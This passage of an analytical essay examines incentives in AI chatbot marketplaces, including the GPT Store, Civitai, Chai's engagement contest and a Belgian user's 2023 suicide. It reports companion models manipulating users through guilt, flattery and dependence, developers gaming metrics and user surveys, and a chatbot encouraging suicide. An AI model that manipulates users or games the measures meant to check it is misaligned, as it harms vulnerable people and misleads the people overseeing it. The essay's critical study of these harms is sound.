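But giving ratings more weight also makes fake ratings more valuable. *Dating with Scambots* (2018) examined families of fraudulent dating apps and found that in ten of them more than 90% of reviews were fake. Almost 97% of the ratings in the fake reviews were five stars. Suppose 100 real users give an app an average of 2.5 stars, and its owner adds 900 fake reviews, of which 97% give five stars and the rest give four. The average becomes

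(100 × 2.5 + 900 × 4.97) / 1,000 ≈ 4.7

That would put a bad app comfortably among those that Fiksu saw rising.

The researchers chose these apps because they were fraudulent, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to ordinary apps, for which nobody seems to have a reliable figure. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) describes a fake-review classifier that its developers ran on the full set of reviews from Apple's store. They concluded that the number of fakes was "non-trivial" but that a precise estimate would need more work. They also doubted Fakespot, a commercial checker that had labelled about 600,000 of Instagram's reviews, or half, as fake.

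Apple removes some apps from its App Store. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) used Apple's guidelines to work out why popular apps had disappeared. It attributed 488 of the removals, or 67.6%, to ranking fraud, which often meant fake reviews or descriptions stuffed with irrelevant search terms. It also found false descriptions in 56.1% of the apps and forbidden content in 55.4%, and many apps had more than one of these problems. In addition, 119 apps, about 16% of the total, tricked users into paying for premium services.

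These percentages show that apps can become popular in a reviewed store while breaking its rules. They cover only popular apps that were already gone from the store, so they don't show how many cheating apps remained.

Most of this cheating would be harder on Chai, because a developer who paid 900 people to vote for his model would also have to get the app to show it to them. But a store's charts and a contest's votes are equally vulnerable to tricks inside the product, such as a companion that pretends to be hurt when its user leaves, because these work on real users who are behaving normally.

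### OpenAI's GPT Store

#### The payments

OpenAI's promise to pay American builders based on engagement led to a small pilot. *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reproduces OpenAI's official FAQ. According to the FAQ, OpenAI was paying a few US builders, chosen because their GPTs were already "popular and engaging", based on usage, and was not accepting anyone else. It hoped to include more builders later and would give details when the pilot ended.

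OpenAI had said it would launch the payment programme in the first quarter of 2024. On 31 March, the last day of that quarter, a builder started a thread called *Does OpenAI keep its promises to the developer community?* He argued that testing payments was not the same as launching them. Another user replied that OpenAI had announced only vague plans and owed builders nothing.

Later threads are more negative. In *Monetizing Custom GPTS*, the builder of the top-rated GPT in one category asked how to earn money from it and learned that OpenAI was sharing revenue only with selected partners. In *Any support for GPT builders with large user bases but no monetization?*, a builder who claimed about a million users had paid for a server for two years and saw no benefit in continuing to maintain his GPTs. These complaints come from disappointed builders, and the answers seem to have come from other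 users, but they fit the terms of the pilot, under which being popular was not enough to be paid.

According to OpenAI, users had created more than 3 million GPTs by the time the store opened. No one had earned anything by then, so payments can't explain why people built so many, though the hope of payment may have helped. One forum user wrote in *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US* that builders had made and promoted their GPTs "on a promise". Some businesses were more cautious. In *Why publishers are hesitant to add their chatbots to OpenAI's GPT Store*, a publishing executive told Digiday that he didn't know what the store's business model was and didn't think anyone else did.

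OpenAI invited builders whose GPTs were already doing well, so in a simple comparison of paid and unpaid builders, popularity that came before the payments would look like an effect of them. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how paying by engagement changes chatbots. OpenAI could have learned more by inviting eligible builders at random, then comparing how those invited and those not invited changed their GPTs.

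GPT builders also had less scope to make users dependent than developers of companion apps do. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders can't read users' conversations, and each conversation starts with no memory of earlier ones. A builder therefore couldn't train a model on transcripts, as Chai's early entrants could, and a GPT couldn't refer to an earlier conversation to draw someone back.

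#### Who gets seen

*A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) describes how OpenAI listed the top 16 GPTs in each category, all of which had more than 100,000 conversations. The list led more people to try those GPTs, which raised their conversation counts further and left the others hard to find.

Suppose a store ranks GPTs by total conversations and lists the top 16. Two equally good GPTs are in 16th and 17th place, with 100,010 and 100,000 conversations. Each gets 100 new conversations a day from searches and shared links, and the first gets another 50 from being on the list. After 100 days, the first has 115,010 and the second has 110,000, so a lead of 10 has grown to about 5,000. The second would need 50% more conversations from searches and links just to stop falling further behind.

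That cutoff would make a good natural experiment. GPTs in 16th and 17th place should be about equally appealing, so if the one on the list grows much faster, the listing is probably the reason. The same comparison could show whether being listed attracts imitators.

Imitation was common. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched six chatbot stores and found 3,509 apps with names close to those of popular ones, and 9,575 cases of apps closely copying what another app did. In the samples they examined, 18.7% of the apps with similar names and 4.9% of the copies did something malicious, such as phishing for personal information or spreading malware.

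#### Chatbots that broke the rules

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues made the largest survey of rule-breaking in the store. They searched it for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested prompts for violations of OpenAI's rules. Two researchers then checked the high-scoring GPTs and counted one as misused only if both agreed.

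Shen and colleagues found 2,051 misused GPTs, or about one in 370. The true share is probably higher, because their method misses GPTs with innocent descriptions. They cite an earlier manual check that found 8 among 1,000 GPTs. By either count, openly rule-breaking GPTs were a very small part of the store.

These are the six most common kinds of misuse. Some GPTs belong to more than one.

| Kind of misuse | Number of GPTs | Average conversations per GPT |
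|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 710 | 361 |
| Fraud | 544 | 578 |
| Economic harm, such as gambling | 338 | 172 |
| Pornography | 174 | 521 |
| Physical harm, such as making weapons | 156 | 57 |
| Malware | 148 | 252 |

Use was more concentrated than the averages suggest. Most rule-breaking GPTs had few users, but one, which rewrote machine-written text so that AI detectors would miss it, was popular enough to rank 18th in the store's writing category. It had about 300,000 conversations, roughly 40% of all conversations with misused GPTs and nearly all of those in the fraud row. The other 543 GPTs in that row averaged fewer than 30 conversations each.

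Misused GPTs had fewer reviews and lower ratings than normal ones. The lowest ratings went to pornographic GPTs and those that violated privacy, and Shen and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI's safeguards may have been stricter in these areas. If so, users may have marked these GPTs down because the safeguards blocked the functions they advertised, rather than for breaking the rules. GPTs that broke the rules more successfully would then have received higher ratings.

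Some misuse clearly didn't depend on the store, because the first misused GPTs appeared on 7 November 2023, the day after OpenAI introduced GPTs and two months before the store opened. But the opening brought a second peak in new GPTs, both misused and normal. The day after the store opened, one builder made 97 GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. To find out whether the store favoured rule-breakers, researchers could compare the share of new GPTs that were misused before and after it opened. If the store attracted more builders of every kind, that share would have stayed about the same.

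Companion GPTs have the same mixture of causes. OpenAI banned GPTs built for romantic companionship, yet *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" returned several. Builders risked removal to offer them, which suggests they expected people to want the GPTs whether or not they ranked on a leaderboard.

OpenAI promised human and automated review when it opened the store, but *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* describes the moderation as very light, citing a TechCrunch survey that found many apparent violations. Reports from outsiders had more effect. Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 were gone two weeks later, the largest removal in their data. Five builders had replaced GPTs that OpenAI took down. One of them dropped the word "jailbroken" from the name and published a new version within about three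 days.

Some violations were invisible to the people writing reviews, so users had no reason to lower their ratings because of them. A GPT can use "Actions", which connect it to outside services and may send them part of what the user types. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and several collected passwords or other sensitive information that OpenAI prohibited them from collecting. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed what they collected.

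#### The end of custom GPTs

By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create or publish GPTs, according to a help page quoted in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). On 11 September, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it would retire GPTs more widely, and on 26 October it stopped most business customers on its Enterprise plan from making new ones. Those customers' existing GPTs will stop working on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 if OpenAI has agreed to a delay.

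OpenAI's stated reason for the retirement is that plugins combine instructions, files and connected apps. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered 'workspace agents' for teams* adds that custom GPTs had never been a key feature of ChatGPT. The retirement shows how much outside developers depend on the platform, but it isn't evidence that ranking by engagement failed. A builder who spent two years gathering users inside ChatGPT can move the instructions to a plugin, but may not be able to move the users.

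### Civitai and images of real people

The harms discussed so far have fallen mostly on users. On Civitai, a repository of AI models that generate images, users are satisfied while other people are harmed. It works much like Hugging Face, and many uploaders fine-tune models to produce a particular style or subject.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 models made to produce realistic images of identifiable people. People had downloaded these models, most of which were on Civitai, almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models analyzed more closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that any of the subjects had consented.

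Not all of these models were for sexual images. Civitai's terms of service prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. The researchers therefore searched tags and descriptions for sexual terms, and still found them on many models. For ethical reasons they didn't generate any images, and they couldn't count the images other people had made. The figures also omit models shared only in private groups.

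*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* covers more of Civitai, with over 40 million images and 230,000 models. It reports a disproportionate rise in sexual and other adult content and a significant number of models that imitate real people. If the two studies' counts are comparable, roughly one in seven models on the site imitated real people.

#### Ranking, demand and technology

None of these figures shows that ranking by popularity caused the problem. People wanted such images before Civitai existed. Hawkins and colleagues note that people used to make them with Photoshop, and that one website for deepfake pornography had received up to 17 million hits in a month. Technology mattered too. Uploads of these models accelerated after a new, openly available image generator came out in August 2024.

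Hosting the models probably made a difference even without any ranking. Someone who wants a fake image of a particular woman may not have the skill or patience to fine-tune a model, but once one person uploads a model of her, hundreds of others only need to download it. A few determined people can therefore use a platform to supply many others.

Comparing Civitai with Hugging Face may not isolate the effect of Civitai's design, even though both hosted versions of the same image generators and prohibited this use. Hawkins and colleagues got their largest count from a "celebrity" label that uploaders could attach to models on Civitai. Hugging Face had no equivalent, so part of the gap between the two sites may reflect how easy the models were to find. The sites may also have attracted different people from the start.

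A better comparison would check whether downloads of similar models rise on other sites after a repository takes down its models of real people. If they rise by as much as the first site lost, demand was driving most of the downloads and the models had just moved to other sites. If total downloads fall, the repository was adding to the harm. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need a site that had changed how it ordered or promoted models without changing what it allowed.

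The argument that users are the best judges does not apply here. Beauchamp defends user choice on the assumption that the person choosing bears the consequences. In this case, the person who downloads the model gets what he wanted, and the download counts as a success. The woman in the picture may never have visited the site, so she cannot vote, rate the model or leave a chat.

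## Whether contest rules can correct the incentives

A third position on these marketplaces is that the results depend on what a platform scores and what it bars, and that neither competition nor user feedback is to blame. For example, if a stranger has turned a woman's likeness into a downloadable model, a ban on such models might help her, but changing how users vote would not. The Alexa Prize teams added games when games raised their ratings, and removed them when Amazon objected. Beauchamp told Latent Space that people "can optimize a score pretty well" with no other information. If so, a platform that wants different chatbots should give developers a different score.

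The earlier example of quality and hook shows how much a better score could achieve. Votes there rewarded quality and hook equally. Suppose the platform also surveys users about how their lives are going, and that the survey score rises with quality, falls with hook and contains some random error. Adding the two scores gives

(quality + hook) + (quality − hook + error) = 2 × quality + error

The hook cancels out when votes and survey scores are combined. Even if the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, the top-scoring entry out of 100 will on average have quality 1.8 units above the mean, the same as when votes alone decided, but its hook will be average instead of 1.8 units above. However, it is hard to find a survey whose scores fall as much as votes rise when a chatbot manipulates people.

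There is also some evidence that a platform can bar harmful content without losing users. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), Lu, Korshuk and colleagues gave five versions of Chai's chatbot to separate groups of new users. An automatic classifier estimated how likely each version's replies were to be safe.

| How Chai made the version | Safety score | Change in day-30 retention |
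|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels | 50.5% | Baseline |
| Trained further on safer books | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' rewritten replies, with unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all the rewritten replies instead | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The same, with a filter that rejects unsafe replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The model trained on all the users' suggestions retained more users than the one trained on only the safe suggestions, as critics of engagement metrics would predict. But adding a filter to the first model increased retention further. This may be because removing unsafe examples from the training data also removed much that users liked, while the filter blocked only the worst replies.

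Lu and colleagues give no margins of error. If these were about as large as those in Chai's reward-model experiment that year, a seven-point gap would be only slightly larger than chance could produce. "Safe" also had a narrow meaning, because the tool that filtered the training data screened for hateful, sexual and violent text. A companion that made people feel guilty about leaving could have counted as safe.

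### Checking models before users meet them

In the contest's first months, each submission had to pass a "safety + integrity checker" before it reached users, according to Chai Research's *Chai Guanaco*. A later description from Chai mentions no check between hosting the model and collecting users' ratings, though that doesn't prove that Chai dropped it.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar check for new characters in more detail. Chai ran thousands of logged conversations through each character, passed its replies to an automatic safety classifier, and discarded the character if the classifier flagged it. To judge whether the app as a whole was getting safer, the company measured the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list covering hate, self-harm, sex and violence. This measure is simple to compute, but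 it would miss manipulative lines such as "If you loved me, you'd stay" and would count a kind conversation about recovering from self-harm as a sign that the app was less safe.

Beauchamp's claim that within a month Chai no longer needed its safety test may also cover only swearing and content that isn't family-friendly, which he had just been talking about. A model that avoids both can still be bad for a vulnerable user.

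Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later asked Chai and three other companion companies about their safeguards between July and September 2025. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai said it red-teamed each model before release, with testers trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Chai said it also used a "family friendly score" to penalise bad outputs in training, and a reward model to stop harmful replies from reaching users. By its own account, Chai was still testing for safety after Beauchamp's interview.

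eSafety nevertheless found serious gaps. Chai had no robust age checks and took no action against users it found to be under age. An outside partner hosted one of its models and checked what users typed but not what the model replied. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on trust and safety. The regulator relied on the companies' answers and didn't test the apps.

Chai's answers don't make clear whether they cover contest entries. Chai classified its main models as either its own or commercial. It listed none as "community fine-tuned", the category that would best fit a hobbyist's model from Hugging Face. But the question excluded models still in testing, so contest entries could have been reaching voters without appearing in the answer. Whether Chai red-teams an entry before voters see it depends on what it counts as a release.

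Chai has since tightened its rules. Chai Research's *Safety Center* says the app is for adults only and that an outside company, Persona, checks ages from a selfie or an identity document. Chai scans every user message for self-harm content, and either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer answer. If users express an intention to harm themselves, it also refers them to crisis services. These measures address several gaps eSafety found, but none targets flattery, guilt or dependence.

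#### What a 90% check leaves behind

Even a good check may not keep rule-breaking models from winning. Suppose 100 developers each enter a model, 20 of the models break the rules, and a check catches 90% of those. That leaves 80 clean entries and two that break the rules. If breaking the rules made no difference to the score, the chance of one of those two winning would be 2 in 82, or about 2.4%.

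Developers are more likely to break a rule when it helps them, however. Suppose the clean models' scores follow a bell curve, and that breaking the rules shifts a model's expected score up by one or two standard deviations. The chance that a rule-breaker wins is then much higher:

| Advantage from breaking the rules | Chance a rule-breaker wins without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% |
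| One standard deviation | 74% | 18% |
| Two standard deviations | 98% | 56% |

The check helps in every row, but it helps least in the rows where the temptation is strongest. Only the highest score matters, and two entries with a large advantage have a good chance of producing it. A second, more thorough check of the winner would therefore help more than spreading the same effort across all 82 entries.

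Developers can also revise and resubmit a model that fails the check. If each revised version has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing, a developer who submits seven has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. Some failures are also hard to provoke in a test, such as the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' chatbots gave only to a few susceptible users.

### Waiting longer than three hours

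Three hours of votes can show that a companion's jokes are funny, but not that it repeats them every night or forgets the name of a user's sister by the following week. Thirty-day retention falls if such faults drive people away. It should also fall when a companion uses cruder kinds of manipulation, such as claiming to need the user, since people in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues said these would make them want to quit.

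Chai could feasibly use both measures. Votes would eliminate most entries within hours, and only the finalists would go on to a retention test. With five finalists a month, a comparison group and 10,000 new users in each group, the test would require 60,000 new users a month.

Retention measures only whether someone is still using the app. Suppose 1,000 people try each of two AI companions. After 30 days, 150 are still using the first one, and ten of them wish they could stop. Another 50, the people it helped most, have left because they feel less lonely and are seeing friends again, and their leaving lowers its retention. The second companion still has 190 users, of whom 70 wish they could stop. It wins on retention by 19% to 15%, although it has fewer contented users, 120 compared with 140.

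A longer test doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) notes that journalists and researchers have linked sustained use of chatbots with emotional dependence, delusions and suicide. Users who are dependent or delusional may be among those who stay longest. To tell them apart from satisfied users, a platform would have to ask people whether they want to use the app less, and ask those who left why.

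### A contest judged by its effects on people

Arena's style control and Meta's warning limit on predicted win rates are both meant to measure users' preferences more accurately. Neither helps if users prefer something that is bad for them. In that case, the platform has to measure welfare more directly, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) was a contest for social media feeds rather than chatbots. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, invited outside teams to submit algorithms for choosing which posts people see. It offered $60,000, split among up to ten finalists, and estimated that recruiting and paying participants would cost about $50,000 for each algorithm it tested. Expert judges chose eight finalists from 21 entries, and those teams then had a month to get their algorithms ready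 for real users.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Three of the five algorithms tested came from the competition, and the organisers chose the other two. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the algorithms or to the platforms' ordinary feeds for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance. Surveys measured outcomes such as political hostility, well-being, news knowledge and how people felt about using the sites, while the extension recorded time spent on the sites.

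On average, the five algorithms reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two main parties by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues compare the change to undoing two and a half years of growth.

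Time spent on the sites changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and rising by 0.32 on X. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, but people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations.

One of the competition's entries, Add News, shows why choosing a measure of welfare is difficult. It added posts from news organisations with a range of political views. It reduced hostility by an estimated 0.044 standard deviations, the largest effect of the five, but worsened users' experience by an estimated 0.068. A vote by users might have eliminated it. Whether it should have won depends on how much reducing hostility matters compared with users' experience, and no survey can settle that.

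The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge think the effects would be larger if a platform adopted these algorithms. They write in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and that people who write posts had no reason to adapt to it. They also say their algorithms went through little user testing, which may explain some of the worse experiences. Members of the team are now building open-source ranking tools for Bluesky and related apps.

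#### Why a welfare leaderboard would be expensive

The challenge shows that outside teams can compete to build algorithms for goals other than engagement, and that the effects on real people can be measured. It didn't test a leaderboard based on welfare, because the judges chose the finalists for scientific interest and practicality before anyone knew the survey results, and entrants couldn't revise their algorithms to improve those results.

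Such a leaderboard would need large samples. With about 1,400 people per algorithm, a simple comparison of two groups' answers has a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations, larger than any of the effects above. Stray and colleagues reduced the noise by comparing changes in each person's answers, but still couldn't tell the algorithms apart. Cutting the simple comparison's margin to 0.02 would take about 19,000 people per algorithm, which would cost nearly $700,000 at the challenge's rate. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the researchers, also discusses the engineering work and the problem of coordinating so many institutions.

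A companion app could survey its own users for much less money, and differences between companions may be larger than differences between feeds. But even a 30-day test may be too short. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

Developers might also learn to influence the survey. A companion model could tell its user every night that he seems happier, until he reports being happier on the platform's survey. Keeping the questions secret would help, and so would using measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as how late at night he is still chatting.

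### Limits on developers

Some remedies restrict what developers can do to win without changing how models are scored. Chai Research's contest rules limit each developer to one account and two submissions at a time. If a test takes three hours, a developer could still test 16 models a day, unless Chai sets a lower daily limit. With that many tries, luck can inflate a developer's best score.

Other machine-learning contests have set firmer limits on submissions. The LLM Efficiency Challenge, in which teams fine-tuned a model on a single graphics processor, allowed three submissions in each track. In DrivenData's *Goodnight Moon, Hello Early Literacy Screening*, anyone who tried to get around the submission limit faced disqualification. These limits reduce the role of luck and give developers fewer chances to find a hook by accident, but they can't stop a hook that works on the first submission.

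Publishing the results of every variant would make luck easier to spot, though Arena declined to. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported on all five of its algorithms, including those with no clear effect on hostility. In a chatbot contest, other people could also use full results to learn what raised a score, by comparing a developer's best model with the near-copies that did worse.

Winners of Chai's contest have two weeks to return their paperwork and receive their prize money about 30 days later, after Chai has reviewed their eligibility and compliance with the rules. Chai could run a retention test and a welfare survey during those 30 days without delaying payment. Neither Chai's rules nor those of the other contests make payment depend on how users fare afterwards.

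Chai Research can also disqualify developers for "metric hacking" and remove them from the leaderboard. The rules on prizes let the company refuse to pay for a model that breaks them, but don't mention recovering money it has already paid. They also don't specify whether a companion that sulks when its user says goodnight counts as metric hacking. Losing a place on the leaderboard may deter developers more than losing money, if Beauchamp is right that payment barely affects how often they submit.

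Chai may change the metric in the middle of a season only if a majority of the participants agree. This rule could hinder reform, because developers who have done well by exploiting a flaw in the metric would have an incentive to vote against fixing it.

### Whether a platform would adopt costly rules

The main objection to all these remedies is that the platform writes the rules and profits from engagement. Surveys cost money, and a platform that rejects a popular model may lose users to a rival that accepts it.

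The conflict is weaker for some kinds of revenue than for others. Chai Research sells subscriptions from $13.99 a month, according to its App Store listing. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for five hours, and longer chats cost Chai more in computing. Subscriptions therefore give Chai more reason to retain subscribers than to lengthen their chats. But the app also shows ads, which presumably earn more the longer people use it, and someone who is dependent on a companion is unlikely to cancel.

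Some rules may also do little harm to user metrics. Chai's filtered chatbot kept more users than the unfiltered one, and the prosocial algorithms increased the time people spent on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms haven't yet found every change that would be good for both society and business. That gives platforms a reason to try safer designs, but not to adopt ones that turn out to lose users.

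Reputation can push a company further, but sometimes only after people have come to harm. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports that Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for users under 18. This shows that a companion platform will sometimes accept a rule that shrinks its audience. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was bankrupt a year later. Rivals could conclude either that Character.AI should have acted sooner or that strict rules are bad for business, and the bankruptcy alone doesn't show which is right.

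App stores have more direct power because Chai depends on them to reach its users, but their incentives are mixed. Beauchamp said that the stores track an app's retention, in-app spending and star rating, and that when these fall, the app ranks lower and gains fewer new users. The stores' charts therefore reward much the same things as an engagement contest. Their safety rules work separately, mostly by controlling who can download an app. In February 2026, for example, Apple announced stricter age checks in Australia for apps rated 18 and over.

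The law has produced the clearest changes so far. After eSafety sent its questions, Chai began redirecting harmful prompts, improved its system for user reports and stopped offering free access in Australia. Another of the four companies, Chub AI, withdrew from the country. The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach, a large sum for a company of Chai's size. American states are also adding duties. The Virginia Division counted 16 chatbot bills signed into law in 2026.

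These pressures have mostly affected what platforms prohibit and whom they admit. The improvements eSafety lists for Chai concern access, prompts and reports, and none changes how the company ranks its models.

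## Who is accountable: the platform, the developer or the base model's maker

Australia's regulator put its questions about companion apps to the companies that run them. When outside developers' models compete on a platform, the developer and the base model's maker also shape what a user reads. If a conversation contributes to serious harm, the platform, the developer and the base model's maker can each blame the other two.

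### What each party controls

Chai has the most control. It chooses the metric, runs the submitted models on its own machines, decides which users chat with them, stores the conversations and can switch a model off.

The developer chooses the base model and the fine-tuning data, and so may know why the model responds as if hurt when a user says goodnight. But after submitting the model, the developer sees only the leaderboard and whatever feedback Chai makes available for download.

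The base model's maker has usually finished its work before the contest entry exists. It chose the original training data and the model's terms of use. It sees none of the conversations and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The developer may also be hard to find, unlike the university teams in the Alexa Prize. Under Chai Research's contest agreement, entrants register through the chat service Discord and submit models under a developer ID. Prize winners must sign eligibility certificates and tax forms, so Chai learns who they are. Chai may know much less about a developer who has never won a prize, even if thousands of people have talked to that developer's model.

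### Tracing harm through a blended chat

Blending makes it harder to find the cause of a harmful reply, because a different model can write each turn. In a chat with 60 replies from a blend of three models, each model will write about 20, usually between 13 and 27. Every reply also depends on what the other two models have already written.

Suppose the first model tells a lonely user that his friends don't understand him. The second says that it is the only one who does. The third suggests that he skip his sister's wedding and stay home to talk. The third model gave the harmful advice, but it might not have done so without the earlier replies. If a harmful exchange develops over five replies, each from one of the three models chosen at random, the chance that one model wrote all five is 1 in 81. The chance that all three contributed is about 62%.

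If Chai records which model wrote each reply, it can identify the one that wrote the worst line, but finding the cause would take an experiment. Chai could replay the conversation many times with the same models, then replace one that didn't write the line with a neutral model and replay it again, counting how often the harmful advice appears. If it appeared in 18 of 300 replays with the original model and 6 of 300 with the neutral one, the difference would probably not be luck, and the original model would share the blame.

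Even this test would be imperfect, since a real user would have responded differently if the replies had been different. Running it also requires the conversation, all three models and Chai's reward model, and only Chai has all of them. A developer who thought Chai had blamed the wrong model would need Chai's help to prove it.

The reward model gives Chai a further share of the responsibility. Suppose 1% of a developer's candidate replies are harmful and Chai uses the reward model to pick the best of 16. The chance that at least one of the 16 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Users would therefore see a harmful reply about 15% of the time if the reward model always favored harmful candidates, and almost never if it always rejected them. The same submission could be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on a filter that the developer doesn't control.

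### Arguments for blaming each party

The argument for holding the platform responsible is that it knows the most, has the most control and earns most of the money. It can test a model before release, limit how many people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the platform has to pay for harm, it also has a reason to change the metric that models compete on.

The main objection to holding the platform liable is that it can't fully understand thousands of models made by strangers. If it must pay for every mistake, it may accept entries only from companies with lawyers and insurance, which would probably exclude the teenager who spent his $1,000 winnings on a computer. The platform could instead show a new model to a few hundred consenting adults first, and require a much more thorough check before making it the default for everyone.

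Developers deserve more blame when they knowingly build in harmful behavior. Deliberately training a companion to threaten self-harm when users leave is worse than using training dialogue that happened to include a few clingy characters. But most hobbyists couldn't pay the damages for a serious injury, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter a careful developer who enters under their own name more than a reckless one who is anonymous.

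The base model's maker is usually furthest from the harm. If it had to answer for everything people later did with the model, it might stop releasing models openly. The case for holding the maker accountable is stronger when the problem was already in the base model, the maker knew about it, and ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't remove it. For example, the base model might readily give instructions for self-harm.

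Several parties can also share responsibility, and the rule for sharing it affects how much an injured user can collect. Suppose a court awards a user $1 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the platform, 25% to the developer and 5% to the base model's maker. If each party owes only its own share and the developer has no money, the user gets $750,000. If the user can collect the full amount from any of them, the platform pays $1 million and tries to recover the others' shares from them. The second rule seems fairer here because the platform, not the user, decided to admit the developer.

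### What Chai's contracts say

Chai Research's undated contest agreement puts a lot of the legal risk on developers. They keep ownership of their models but give Chai a free, permanent and irrevocable licence to use, change and sell them. It is unclear whether every entrant or only the winner grants this licence, because the agreement's introduction covers all entrants while the detailed wording refers to the "winning Submission". A winner who later decided that their model was dangerous could ask Chai to stop using it, but couldn't cancel the licence.

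Developers also promise that their submissions don't break any applicable law, American or foreign. This is a lot to ask of a hobbyist when the app has users in many countries. In another clause, they promise that they are the "sole and exclusive owner" of the submission, but most of a fine-tuned model is another organisation's work. An earlier clause more realistically allows material "used by permission".

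The most important term is an indemnity, in which developers promise to cover Chai's losses and legal fees from any outsider's claim related to their involvement in the contest. The agreement sets no maximum and doesn't require the developer to have been at fault. Read literally, it could make a hobbyist pay for harm caused partly by Chai ranking models by the wrong metric. But the indemnity applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so a court could refuse to enforce some of it.

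The agreement also states that entering the contest creates no employment or agency relationship, which would help Chai argue that a developer wasn't acting on its behalf. But an injured user never signed the agreement, so it can't by itself take away her claim against Chai. It mainly affects who bears the cost afterwards.

Prize winners must give Chai their code and documentation, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it couldn't have known how a winning model was made. But the requirement doesn't explicitly include training data, and the dialogues a companion chatbot was trained on may reveal more than its code.

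Users agree to different terms, Chai Research's *End User License Agreement* (2026), under which Chai is "solely responsible" for the app and its content and must handle product liability claims from users and anyone else. These clauses protect Apple and Google, whose stores distribute the app, and don't mention contest developers. Chai limits its liability to intentional wrongdoing and gross negligence in most cases, but the limit doesn't apply to injuries to "life, limb, or health". An injured user would therefore go to Chai first, and Chai could then try to recover the money from the developer.

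The same agreement makes users solely responsible for what they contribute to the app, presumably including the characters they write. Other platforms also pass responsibility to outsiders. OpenAI requires outside developers to promise that their apps comply with the law, and it reserves the right to review the apps without accepting a duty to monitor them.

### The death of a Belgian user in 2023

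The best-known death linked to Chai appears to have involved the company's own model. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarises a report by the newspaper La Libre about a Belgian man in his thirties with two young children. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and confided in a chatbot called Eliza for six weeks before he died by suicide.

His widow found the conversations after his death and showed them to La Libre. According to the newspaper, the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning, expressed love for him and did not try to dissuade him when he mentioned suicide. His widow had been worried about his mental state before the conversations, but she believes he would still be alive without them, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees.

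Their view deserves weight because they knew him, but it doesn't prove what caused his death. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) reports that he had a history of psychological difficulties. The public accounts rely on the widow, the psychiatrist and the conversations, not on court findings.

De Standaard also tested the app by posing as a depressed user, and found that it could encourage suicide without showing a warning. The app had a filter for sexually explicit content, but users could turn it off. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told the newspaper that the bots were meant to be friends and that the small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new message that directed people who mentioned suicide to an aid organisation.

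Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that after Chai added the new message, the chatbot still gave Vice journalists very harmful information when they asked for it directly. Chai's later safeguards, such as scanning every message for self-harm content, go much further than the 2023 message.

Rialan and William Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had trained the model itself, starting from GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Rialan said it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, because Chai had done "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging". None of the three reports mentions a contest entry, and Rialan's account rules one out. It is less clear who wrote the character. The app's default bot was named Eliza, but searching for that name also brought up several versions made by users.

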